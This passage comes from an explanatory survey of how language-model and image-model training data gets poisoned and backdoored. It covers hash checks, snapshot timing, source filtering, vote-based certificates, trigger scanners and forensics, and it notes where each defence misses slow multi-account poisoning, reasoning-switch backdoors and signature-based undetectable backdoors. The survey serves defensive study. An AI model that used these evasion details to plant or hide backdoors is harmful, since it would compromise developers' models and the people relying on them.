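The company can also compare the update with older data. If 400 accounts contributed to the update, each would have sent about 12 messages on average, and an account that sent 250 would stand out. If each topic normally accounts for a tenth of the messages, every label should appear about 500 times in the update, with a standard error of 21, but the attacker's label appears about 725 times. The excess would be just as noticeable with clean-label poisoning, because the attacker's added messages increase the label's total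 whether or not the label is correct.

The clearest sign would be how often the trigger phrase appears. If it occurs in one ordinary message in 10,000, the update should contain it at most once, but the phrase appears there about 250 times.

A patient attacker with many accounts would be harder to notice. Suppose the attacker sends each of the 250 messages from a different account and spreads them over 50 weekly updates, so that each update of 5,000 messages contains five of them. No account would stand out. The table compares what the other checks would show.

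| | Whole dataset after one update | The one update | One of 50 slow updates | All 50 slow updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 0.025% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Excess of the attacker's label, in standard errors | 0.7 | 10.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Messages with the phrase, expected → found | 100 → 350 | 0.5 → 250 | 0.5 → 5.5 | 25 → 275 |

The label count can't detect the slow attack, and the phrase count for a single week isn't much better. If the company tracks 100,000 equally rare phrases, about 17 of them will occur five or more times in a given week by chance. But over the whole year, the attacker's phrase occurs 11 times as often as expected, so the company can detect it by comparing the dataset with a version from a year ago. To do this, it has to keep the old messages or their phrase counts, because the words in a message can't be recovered from its hash.

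These figures come from simple arithmetic, and real updates would vary more. A product recall could produce the same pattern, with hundreds of messages that contain a new phrase and share a label, so a person has to review what the comparison finds. Counting phrases also works only if the trigger is a phrase. If the trigger is a topic that customers can describe in many ways, it may not make any single phrase unusually common.

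### When harmless files change too

For datasets that consist of web links, Carlini and colleagues recommended including a hash of each picture. If the download program discards any picture that doesn't match its hash, this stops every swap made after the maintainer computed the hashes.

However, websites often change pictures for ordinary reasons. They may resize or crop them, save them in another format, or upload a sharper version, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured how many hashes had changed in CC-3M, for which they had the original pictures from 2018. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A developer who enforced the check would have discarded 1.8 million available pictures and kept a third of the original dataset. Nearly all of the discarded pictures were probably harmless,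 since the researchers searched CC-3M for real attacks and found none.

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when a picture changes only slightly, so using one would keep more of the harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it secure, because an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

The guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI suggests that maintainers periodically download the pictures again and either remove the changed ones or flag them for review. At five seconds per picture, reviewing 1.8 million would take 2,500 hours. That may be acceptable for an organisation that wants to keep using the dataset, but the review only works if reviewers can recognise poisoned pictures, and they might not if the attacker used clean-label poisoning.

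The check also relies on an honest maintainer. Someone who took over the maintainer's account could publish a new list with new hashes, or give one developer a different list from everyone else's. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest a public log of the links, captions and hashes, modelled on the logs of certificates for secure websites. Developers could then confirm they had all received the same list, although the log wouldn't show whether the list was harmless.

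### Later and less predictable snapshots

Hashes don't help against a malicious edit made just before a snapshot, because the curator computes the hashes after the edit. But the curator can force the attacker to keep the edit in place for longer, which gives volunteers more time to undo it.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two ways for Wikipedia to do this. One is to copy its articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when it would copy a particular one. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism on the English Wikipedia. If the snapshot takes 24 hours, a malicious edit that lasts 2.5 hours would have about a 10% chance of ending up in it.

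This calculation assumes that every malicious edit lasts for the average time. According to the researchers' figures, about a tenth of the edits that volunteers eventually undo last more than a day, and random order would not protect against those. The researchers also note that an attacker with several accounts could restore the edit after it is removed.

The other option is to copy the articles, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators made during the wait. Excluding everyone else's edits prevents the attacker from using that time to make more changes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot.

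Neither method works if nobody recognises the edit as malicious, and a moderator has no reason to undo a change that looks correct. Articles with few readers and Wikipedias with few moderators would remain easier targets. Poison in ordinary prose, like Hu and colleagues' most effective documents, could remain after a delay of any length if it also read like a normal encyclopedia article.

### Comparing whole sources

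Source records can be used to filter training data as well as to trace a problem afterwards. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that groups training data by source, such as a sensor, a user account or a version of a device's software. For each group, the method trains one model with the group and one without it, then tests both on samples known to be clean. If the model without the group scores higher, the method deletes the group.

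Poisoned records have a more visible effect together than separately. Testing records in groups also takes much less training than the older method it builds on, which retrained the model at least once per record.

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a network in which compromised devices sent only poisoned records and honest devices sent only clean ones. The table shows the model's average accuracy when each device sent 50 records. The task had two classes, so guessing would give 50%.

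| Compromised devices | All poison removed | No defence | Source filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

The filter usually helped a great deal, but when 10% of devices were compromised, the model did slightly worse with it than with no defence. The results also depended on how many records each device sent, and with 100 per device, the filter stopped helping once half the devices were compromised. It needs enough trusted data too. In a test with two dishonest devices out of twelve, it began to help only with about 120 trusted samples, and it removed nearly all the poison with 280.

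A second version requires no trusted samples. It puts half of each source's records into the training set and half into the test set, and leaves a source out of both when evaluating it. In a small simulation with 200 clean and 30 poisoned records, removing the poison only from the training set lowered the test score from 82% to 78%, because the test set still contained poison, which favored the poisoned model. Removing the poisoned source's records from the test set too raised the score to 93%, and the filter correctly identified the source. Without a record of where each sample came from, the developer wouldn't know which test samples to leave out.

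All of these attacks were meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues did not test backdoors, and the filter would probably miss them. In the model that Seddik and Seddik analysed, a backdoor changes clean accuracy only in proportion to the square of the poison fraction, so the scores with and without the attacker's records would differ mostly by chance. The filter deletes a source whenever the model scores even slightly higher without it, so it could easily delete honest sources and keep the attacker's.

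An attacker can also supply useful data along with the poison. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, poisoned datasets consisting mostly of genuine examples raised the benchmark score, so this filter would have kept them.

Grouping by source could still be useful with a different test, such as one that searches each source's records for an unusual phrase or a cluster in the network's internal numbers. The attacker's best response would be to spread the poison over many sources. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work.

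### Proving which data a model was trained on

A company that trains its own model can check the manifest just before the run, but a customer who buys a finished model has to trust the seller's account of the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to test that account.

The trainer gives an auditor the training data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The auditor could in theory repeat the whole run, but this would take as much computation as the original training. Small hardware differences would also produce slightly different weights even if the trainer was honest.

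Choi and colleagues instead make the run depend on the exact dataset. Training normally uses a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the samples. They compute the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training samples, and r is a random number that lets the trainer run the same data more than once. Changing one bit of one sample changes the seed and therefore produces a completely different order. To pass off another dataset as the real one, a trainer would have to find one whose order also fitted the checkpoints, and the only known way to do that is to guess. Choi and colleagues note that a hash tree would let the trainer reveal only the samples the auditor needs to see.

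The auditor then has to check that the model really saw the samples in that order. Models remember recent samples better than older ones. For each sample d and checkpoint W, the auditor computes

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out samples − loss on d.

M should be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If the trainer invented a checkpoint or left out many of the samples, this pattern disappears. Testing 1% of the samples in each part of the run takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The auditor can also repeat any part of the run that looks suspicious.

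The method is much worse at detecting extra data, since the auditor can't test samples she doesn't know about. In experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of the 18 parts of a training run. The memory test didn't detect the addition. However, the weights changed by an unusual amount in that part, and repeating that part of the training revealed the difference, even when the addition was only 5% of the part's data, or about 25 million tokens. That is nearly 60 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through small additions. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, because the data don't exist before training starts.

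A more basic limit is that the method is meant to catch a dishonest trainer, but in training-only poisoning the trainer is honest and doesn't know about the poison. She would report the dataset truthfully, and the auditor would correctly confirm that the model had trained on it. That confirmation would not show that the declared dataset was harmless, though it is useful for ruling out a large undeclared dataset or identifying which models trained on a version later found to be poisoned.

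### Which monitor catches which change

The table compares four monitors against five ways poison can get into a dataset. "Possibly" means that the monitor examines the poison, but someone will recognise it only if it looks unusual enough.

| Change | Hash check | Delayed or random snapshot | Version comparison | Comparison of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering after approval | Yes | No | Yes, if it covers the stored files | No |
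| Changed web content | Yes, if the hash predates the change | No | Yes, if an earlier download exists | Possibly |
| Malicious edit just before a snapshot | No | Usually | Possibly | Possibly |
| Dishonest contributor with valid access | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Poison in the first version | No | No | No | Possibly |

A tampered record usually keeps its original source entry, so comparing sources would not separate it from untampered records. But a swapped picture's source is a web domain, so if the domain has changed hands, reviewers can examine all its pictures together.

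If volunteers undid a last-minute edit after a snapshot, the text would appear in that snapshot but not the next, and comparing the two might provide a clue. But a developer who had already trained on the first snapshot would find out too late to prevent the backdoor.

A dishonest contributor signs his changes with a valid key, and the company approves them like anyone else's. The signatures become useful once somebody finds one poisoned record, because the company can then use the log to find everything else he submitted. If the poison was in the first version, there is no earlier version to compare it with. The company could inspect that version as thoroughly as it can and monitor later changes, but the monitoring would not catch any poison the inspection missed.

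Text from the open web is the hardest to monitor. A poisoned comment that was already on a page when the crawler first visited is part of the dataset's first version, so it doesn't show up as a change. Comparing later crawls isn't useful either. Carlini and colleagues point out that the web has no trusted original copy and no curator looking for malicious edits, and that a page can change by any amount between visits. They suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need many websites, but the developer would also lose anything that appears only once, which probably includes a lot of original material.

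### What guidance and law ask for

The May 2025 guidance recommends most of these measures, including hashes for raw data, hash checks at download and delayed or randomised snapshots. It also advises developers to sign a dataset when they take it in and to store any lasting change, such as a cropped picture, as a new entry. It advises organisations against using web-crawled data they can't check properly until some system for establishing trust exists.

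None of this is compulsory. CISA only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read its guidance (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). NIST also describes its attack taxonomy, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), as voluntary guidance.

The agencies call filtering malicious data out of web-scale datasets "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing precise methods is impractical. Some of their other advice doesn't suit backdoors. They recommend watching the model's performance and treating an abrupt change as a sign of an attack and a gradual one as ordinary drift in the data, but a working backdoor causes neither kind of change. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples, which looks unreliable given Souly and colleagues' results.

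The EU's AI Act creates legal duties only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage their training data properly, which includes considering how they collected it and where it came from. Article 15(5), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5*, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training dataset, and names data poisoning.

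Neither article requires manifests, hashes or a test for backdoors. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions only suitable measures such as security controls, and the law firm Lewis Silkin commented that the Act does little to indicate what would be appropriate. A European standard, prEN 18282, may provide the detail, but it is listed as a draft. Its scope, as given in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* entry, largely repeats the wording of the law.

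The duties also don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### How much developers use these measures

There is little public evidence of how widely hashes are used to check datasets, and much of it comes from Carlini and colleagues' study of ten image datasets. Only two, the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes. Neither had an official download program, so the researchers examined the six most popular unofficial ones for each dataset. Only one of each six could check the hashes, and the one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate script. Most people who downloaded the datasets with these programs therefore had no protection, even though the hashes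 were available.

The maintainers of six of the other datasets added hashes when the researchers asked them to. This doesn't show how many developers check the hashes, and developers have a strong reason not to, since checking them removes 1.8 million pictures from CC-3M.

Outsiders know even less about companies that build commercial models, because they can rarely see whether a company signs its manifests or checks hashes before training. The agencies suggest that customers ask suppliers for a formal certificate that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier could honestly sign it for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

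## Safeguards when poisoned data is not caught

Some poisoned samples may get past both inspection and monitoring. A developer can still train in a way that limits the effect a few samples can have, or examine the finished model for signs of a backdoor. If both fail, she may be able to trace the harm to the samples that caused it.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a certified defence, which is a training method with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned samples cannot change a given prediction. The developer splits the training set into k parts and trains a separate model on each. To classify a photograph, she runs all k models and takes the answer with the most votes.

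A hash function assigns each sample to a part. It computes a number from the sample's contents, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and the remainder after division by k gives the part. Because the assignment doesn't depend on other samples, adding or deleting one sample changes only one part and affects at most one model. Training also has to be repeatable, so the developer sorts the samples in each part and fixes the random seed.

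The proof holds however the poison works, because it assumes the worst case, where one poisoned sample gives the attacker complete control over the model trained on the part of the data that contains it.

Suppose 100 models vote on a photograph of a dog, and 70 answer "dog" and 30 answer "ship". Each poisoned sample can move at most one vote from "dog" to "ship", which reduces the margin of 40 by two. After 19 poisoned samples, "dog" still wins by 51 to 49. After 20, the vote is tied, and the method settles ties in favour of the class with the lower number. If that is "dog", the attacker needs a 21st sample and the certificate is 20. If it is "ship", 20 samples are enough for him and the certificate is only 19. In general,

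r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where r is the certificate, n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and a rival, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the developer uses the rival that gives the smallest r.

The certificate counts additions and deletions. Replacing an image counts as one of each, and it can affect two models because the new image may fall in a different part of the training data. A certificate of 20 therefore covers 20 additions or 10 replacements, and a certificate of 19 covers 19 additions or 9 replacements. Yang, Chen and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 replaced 20 images, which counts as 40 changes and exceeds both certificates.

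The developer can only count the votes of models trained on the data she has, which may already contain poison. The proof still holds, because turning the poisoned dataset back into the clean one takes as many changes as the attacker made. If no set of 20 changes to her dataset could alter the answer, undoing the attacker's 20 changes couldn't alter it either.

To stop a backdoor, the vote must be correct on the triggered photograph. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that the guarantee covers triggered inputs if the trigger wouldn't have fooled models trained on clean data. But a certificate for a photograph without the trigger doesn't apply to the same photograph with it. The developer would have to count votes on every input the deployed system receives, and she still wouldn't know whether the attacker had poisoned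 more samples than the certificate allows.

### What the guarantee costs

The certificate can never exceed k/2, so using more parts allows a larger one but leaves less data to train each model. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the largest number of additions and deletions for which at least half the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
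|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The MNIST figures are impressive, but MNIST can be learned from a few dozen digits. On CIFAR-10, a certificate of nine changes covers only four replaced images. The vote was right 70% of the time, whereas the single networks in Yang, Chen and colleagues' experiments scored about 94%. Some of that gap comes from the choice of network. Splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 made the certificate smaller, because models trained on only 200 images each disagree too often for the vote to have a wide margin.

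Wang and Feizi tried the method on a reduced-resolution ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. One model trained on everything scored 52.5%. A vote among three models scored 35.9%, and a vote among 16 scored 18.3%, even though 16 models can certify at most eight changes. This loss of accuracy was a bigger obstacle than computing power. Wang and Feizi cut the total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9 by making each network narrower, although classifying the 50,000 test images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

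*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean samples to predict accurately, it can tolerate only about N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of N. If the conjecture holds, training models on separate parts of the data and having them vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the developer uses the most data-efficient learner available.

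In practice, the vote can stop more poison than the certificate guarantees. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with a black square as the trigger. With 32 poisoned images, the backdoor succeeded 70.3% of the time against one model and 22.5% against 16 voting models. With 384 poisoned images, the vote hardly helped, lowering the success rate from 98.3% to 97.3%. The vote worked much better against a one-pixel trigger, which needed far more poison. With 1,281 poisoned images, it cut the success rate from 67.4% to 0.35%.

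Splitting the data keeps the fraction of poisoned samples in each part about the same, but each model trains on fewer of them. Wang and Feizi found that attacks weaken when this number falls, even if the fraction stays constant. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus.

Certificates are much larger when the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and Levine and Feizi reached a median certificate of 392 wrong labels on CIFAR-10 at 89% accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by calculating how many wrong labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to control it. In the 70 to 30 vote, if "dog" wins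 ties, the attacker has to change 21 votes. If changing each model's vote took three wrong labels, the attacker would need 63, and the certificate would rise from 20 to 62.

With this calculation, splitting the training data into 10 parts could certify predictions on CIFAR-10 against up to 26.5% more wrong labels than splitting it into 1,000 parts without it. The exact version of the calculation applies only to idealised, infinitely wide networks. More importantly, a certificate that covers only labels doesn't protect against a backdoor attacker, who also adds a trigger to the images.

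### Votes among language models

To certify a pretrained model against Souly and colleagues' 250 added documents, a developer would need to train at least 500 models on separate parts of the corpus. With a corpus of 260 billion tokens, each model would get 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 26-million-parameter model, 500 times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model that the whole corpus could train.

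Fine-tuning is more suitable because all the models can start from the same pretrained one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part to choose among 150 software tools. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change the vote to a different valid tool call.

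On one graphics processor, running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but would not reduce the total computation. The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model already had a backdoor, all 500 copies would start with it.

Longer text is much harder to protect than a choice of tool, which resembles classification. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the models have to agree on each token before they produce the next, and a passage is only as safe as its least certain token. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts. On average, the standard method guaranteed about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed example, and less than one token against nine.

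It is easier to guarantee that an attacker can't force one particular harmful answer. With the same 20 parts, this guarantee held for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and for eight or nine tokens against nine changes. But the developer has to specify the harmful answer in advance, and she usually doesn't know what an attacker would plant.

### Reconstructing the trigger from a finished model

Most developers train one model on all their data, and many download one that somebody else trained. They can still search the model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, was an early program for searching image classifiers. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any photograph to that class.

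Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, write a search of this kind as the minimisation, over a mask m and a pattern p, of

average loss of f(x·(1 − m) + p·m) on class c + λ·|m|.

Here x is a clean photograph and f is the model. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pattern replaces the photograph. The first term is small when the patch makes the model output c. The second term grows with the size of the mask, and λ sets its weight.

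A developer can check a trained model for a backdoor by searching, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign arbitrary photographs to that class. A clean model normally labels them "ship" only if the patch is large and looks something like a ship, but a model with a backdoor may need only a tiny patch for one class. A class that needs a much smaller patch than the others is therefore suspicious. The search requires some clean photographs and access to the weights, but not the training data. It also gives the developer a candidate trigger, which she can add to her test photographs to measure an attack success rate.

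The weak point is the assumption that planted triggers are small and natural ones are large. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a counterexample in an unpoisoned ImageNet model. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The two birds look alike, and the patch contained the features that distinguish them.

Such natural triggers cause many false alarms. In TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The second round included 552 clean models that classified synthetic traffic signs. The patches planted in the backdoored models covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Liu, Shen and colleagues ran ABS, a scanner similar to Neural Cleanse, with a trigger-size limit high enough to include the largest patches, and it flagged more than 400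 of the clean models. A lower limit would have reduced the false alarms but missed the larger triggers.

EX-RAY is designed to distinguish the two kinds of trigger using the network's internal activations. It finds the smallest set of internal features that must be swapped between images of two classes to swap the model's classifications. It then does the same for images with and without the reconstructed patch. If the two sets overlap heavily, the patch probably consists of ordinary differences between the classes, and EX-RAY treats the alarm as false.

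In tests on thousands of models, the overlap test removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, but it increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. It needs clean samples of every class and a candidate trigger that a scanner has already found. When a planted trigger is made of features from the target class, the test can't distinguish it from a natural one, for the same reason that Khaddaj and colleagues couldn't distinguish planted hats from real ones.

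Arazzi and Nocera look for the backdoor's target class before its trigger. They train a small add-on that pushes the model towards each class in turn. If a backdoor already leads to that class, the add-on should need to change the model only slightly, in a direction that the existing weights support. They run the test once with clean samples and once with artificial images generated from the model.

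The two versions agreed on a class for 70% of the 89 models with dirty-label backdoors, and that class was the attacker's target in 98.4% of those cases. When they disagreed, a shortlist of about two classes contained the target 63% of the time. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would. All 89 models had a backdoor, so these figures don't provide a false-alarm rate. Reconstructing the trigger afterwards failed when the trigger changed the whole image, such as by warping it.

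### Scanners for language models

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. A search can adjust pixels gradually, but a token is either present or absent. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. There is also no short list of classes to try, because the planted behaviour could be any text.

*BAIT* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed text also learns strong links between that text's successive tokens. Given the first token, it may continue with the rest unusually confidently, even without the trigger. BAIT tries possible first tokens and looks for such continuations. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 language models and reported better results than five other methods. However, it depends on the attacker having planted a fixed text, which Souly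 and colleagues' gibberish and language-switching backdoors don't have.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce pieces of its memorised training data, which may include poisoned examples, and tests fragments of them as possible triggers. The scanner looks for characteristic changes in the output probabilities and in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but the model must have memorised enough of the poisoned data to reveal it. This is likely after fine-tuning on a small dataset, but a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus may leave much less to extract.

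### Does step-by-step reasoning weaken a backdoor?

A model that writes out its reasoning may detect that something is wrong before it answers. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tested an attack on the reasoning itself. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 worked solutions plus poisoned ones in which the reasoning switched to a different problem halfway through. The questions and final answers stayed clean. The problem itself served as the trigger, so the attack used no special phrase.

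At the highest poison fraction, about 17%, the reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 63.75% of tests, but only 14% of final answers were about the wrong problem. Foerster and colleagues interpret this gap as an emerging robustness to backdoors, which they attribute partly to models' ability to correct themselves.

Foerster and colleagues' own results suggest a simpler explanation. The poisoned examples had clean answers, so training taught the model to answer normally after bad reasoning. When they also poisoned the answer for one link in the chain of problems, 84% of the model's answers for that link were poisoned. The model openly corrected itself only 17 times in 680 outputs. The success of the *Thought-Transfer* attack on reasoning models is further evidence that written reasoning is not a dependable defence.

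Fixed rules can block a backdoor when they make the attacker's answer impossible. Corallo, Conti and colleagues tested this in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), using systems in which a neural network interprets an image and a separate program applies logical rules to the result. Suppose the network reads a single digit and the program adds 7. The total must lie between 7 and 16, so no trigger can produce 3, but a trigger that makes the network misread the digit can still produce 12. In their tests, the rules helped considerably when they excluded the attacker's target, but only a little when the attack aimed for any wrong answer. A language model's written reasoning doesn't enforce such rules, so the result doesn't extend to it.

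### Tracing an incident to its training samples

If a backdoor escapes all these checks, its first use may give the developer both an input that contains the trigger and the output the attacker wanted. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes how to trace such an incident back to the poisoned samples.

Suppose someone reports that the ship classifier has labelled a marked photograph of a dog "ship". The method groups the 50,000 training photographs by their effect on the model's weights. It then adjusts the model to approximate one trained without one of these groups, which takes much less computation than retraining. If the adjusted model is still just as likely to label the dog a ship, that group probably didn't cause the error, so the method rules it out. The method then regroups the remaining photographs and repeats the test until only the suspected poison is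 left.

Shan and colleagues tested a method that traces an attack back to the poisoned training samples that made it possible. They used image and malware classifiers, with three dirty-label and three clean-label attacks. More than 98% of the samples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found more than 96% of all the poisoned samples. The method starts from the behaviour seen in the incident, so unlike a detector that inspects the dataset before training, it needs no assumption about what kind of feature is suspicious.

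The developer can trace the backdoor to particular training samples only if she kept the training data itself, not just its hashes. If her dataset was a list of links, downloading it again might not help, since the attacker could have replaced the poisoned pictures with the originals. Once she has the suspect samples, she can look up where they came from in the manifest.

Somebody also has to recognise the incident and save the exact input. This is easier when a model mislabels a photograph than when an agent runs one bad command after reading hundreds of files. For language models, grouping hundreds of millions of documents by their effect on billions of weights would take far more computation than anything in Shan and colleagues' tests.

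### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Examining a finished model can't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are too hard for computers. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could later sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

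"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes one backdoor that uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature and, if they do, changes its answer. Without the secret key held by the company that planted the backdoor, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so testing its answers won't reveal the backdoor. Someone reading the model's code might still notice the signature check.

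A second construction goes undetected even under a full inspection of the weights and training data, but it works only for certain simple kinds of network. The company uses the agreed data and follows the training algorithm. It cheats only in choosing the random numbers, which look random to anyone without the key. Spectral methods would not detect this backdoor because the training data contains no poisoned samples.

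Both constructions require control over the trainer's side of the process, which an attacker who can only poison the training data doesn't have. They therefore threaten customers who buy a finished model, but not developers who train their own model using their own random numbers.

The proof does not settle whether poisoned data alone could produce an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think it probably couldn't, and cite the success of spectral defences. That is weak support, because spectral signatures did poorly in Lin and colleagues' comparison. But a defence can miss a backdoor that another efficient test could find, and nobody has proved that training-only poisoning can produce one that no efficient test could find.
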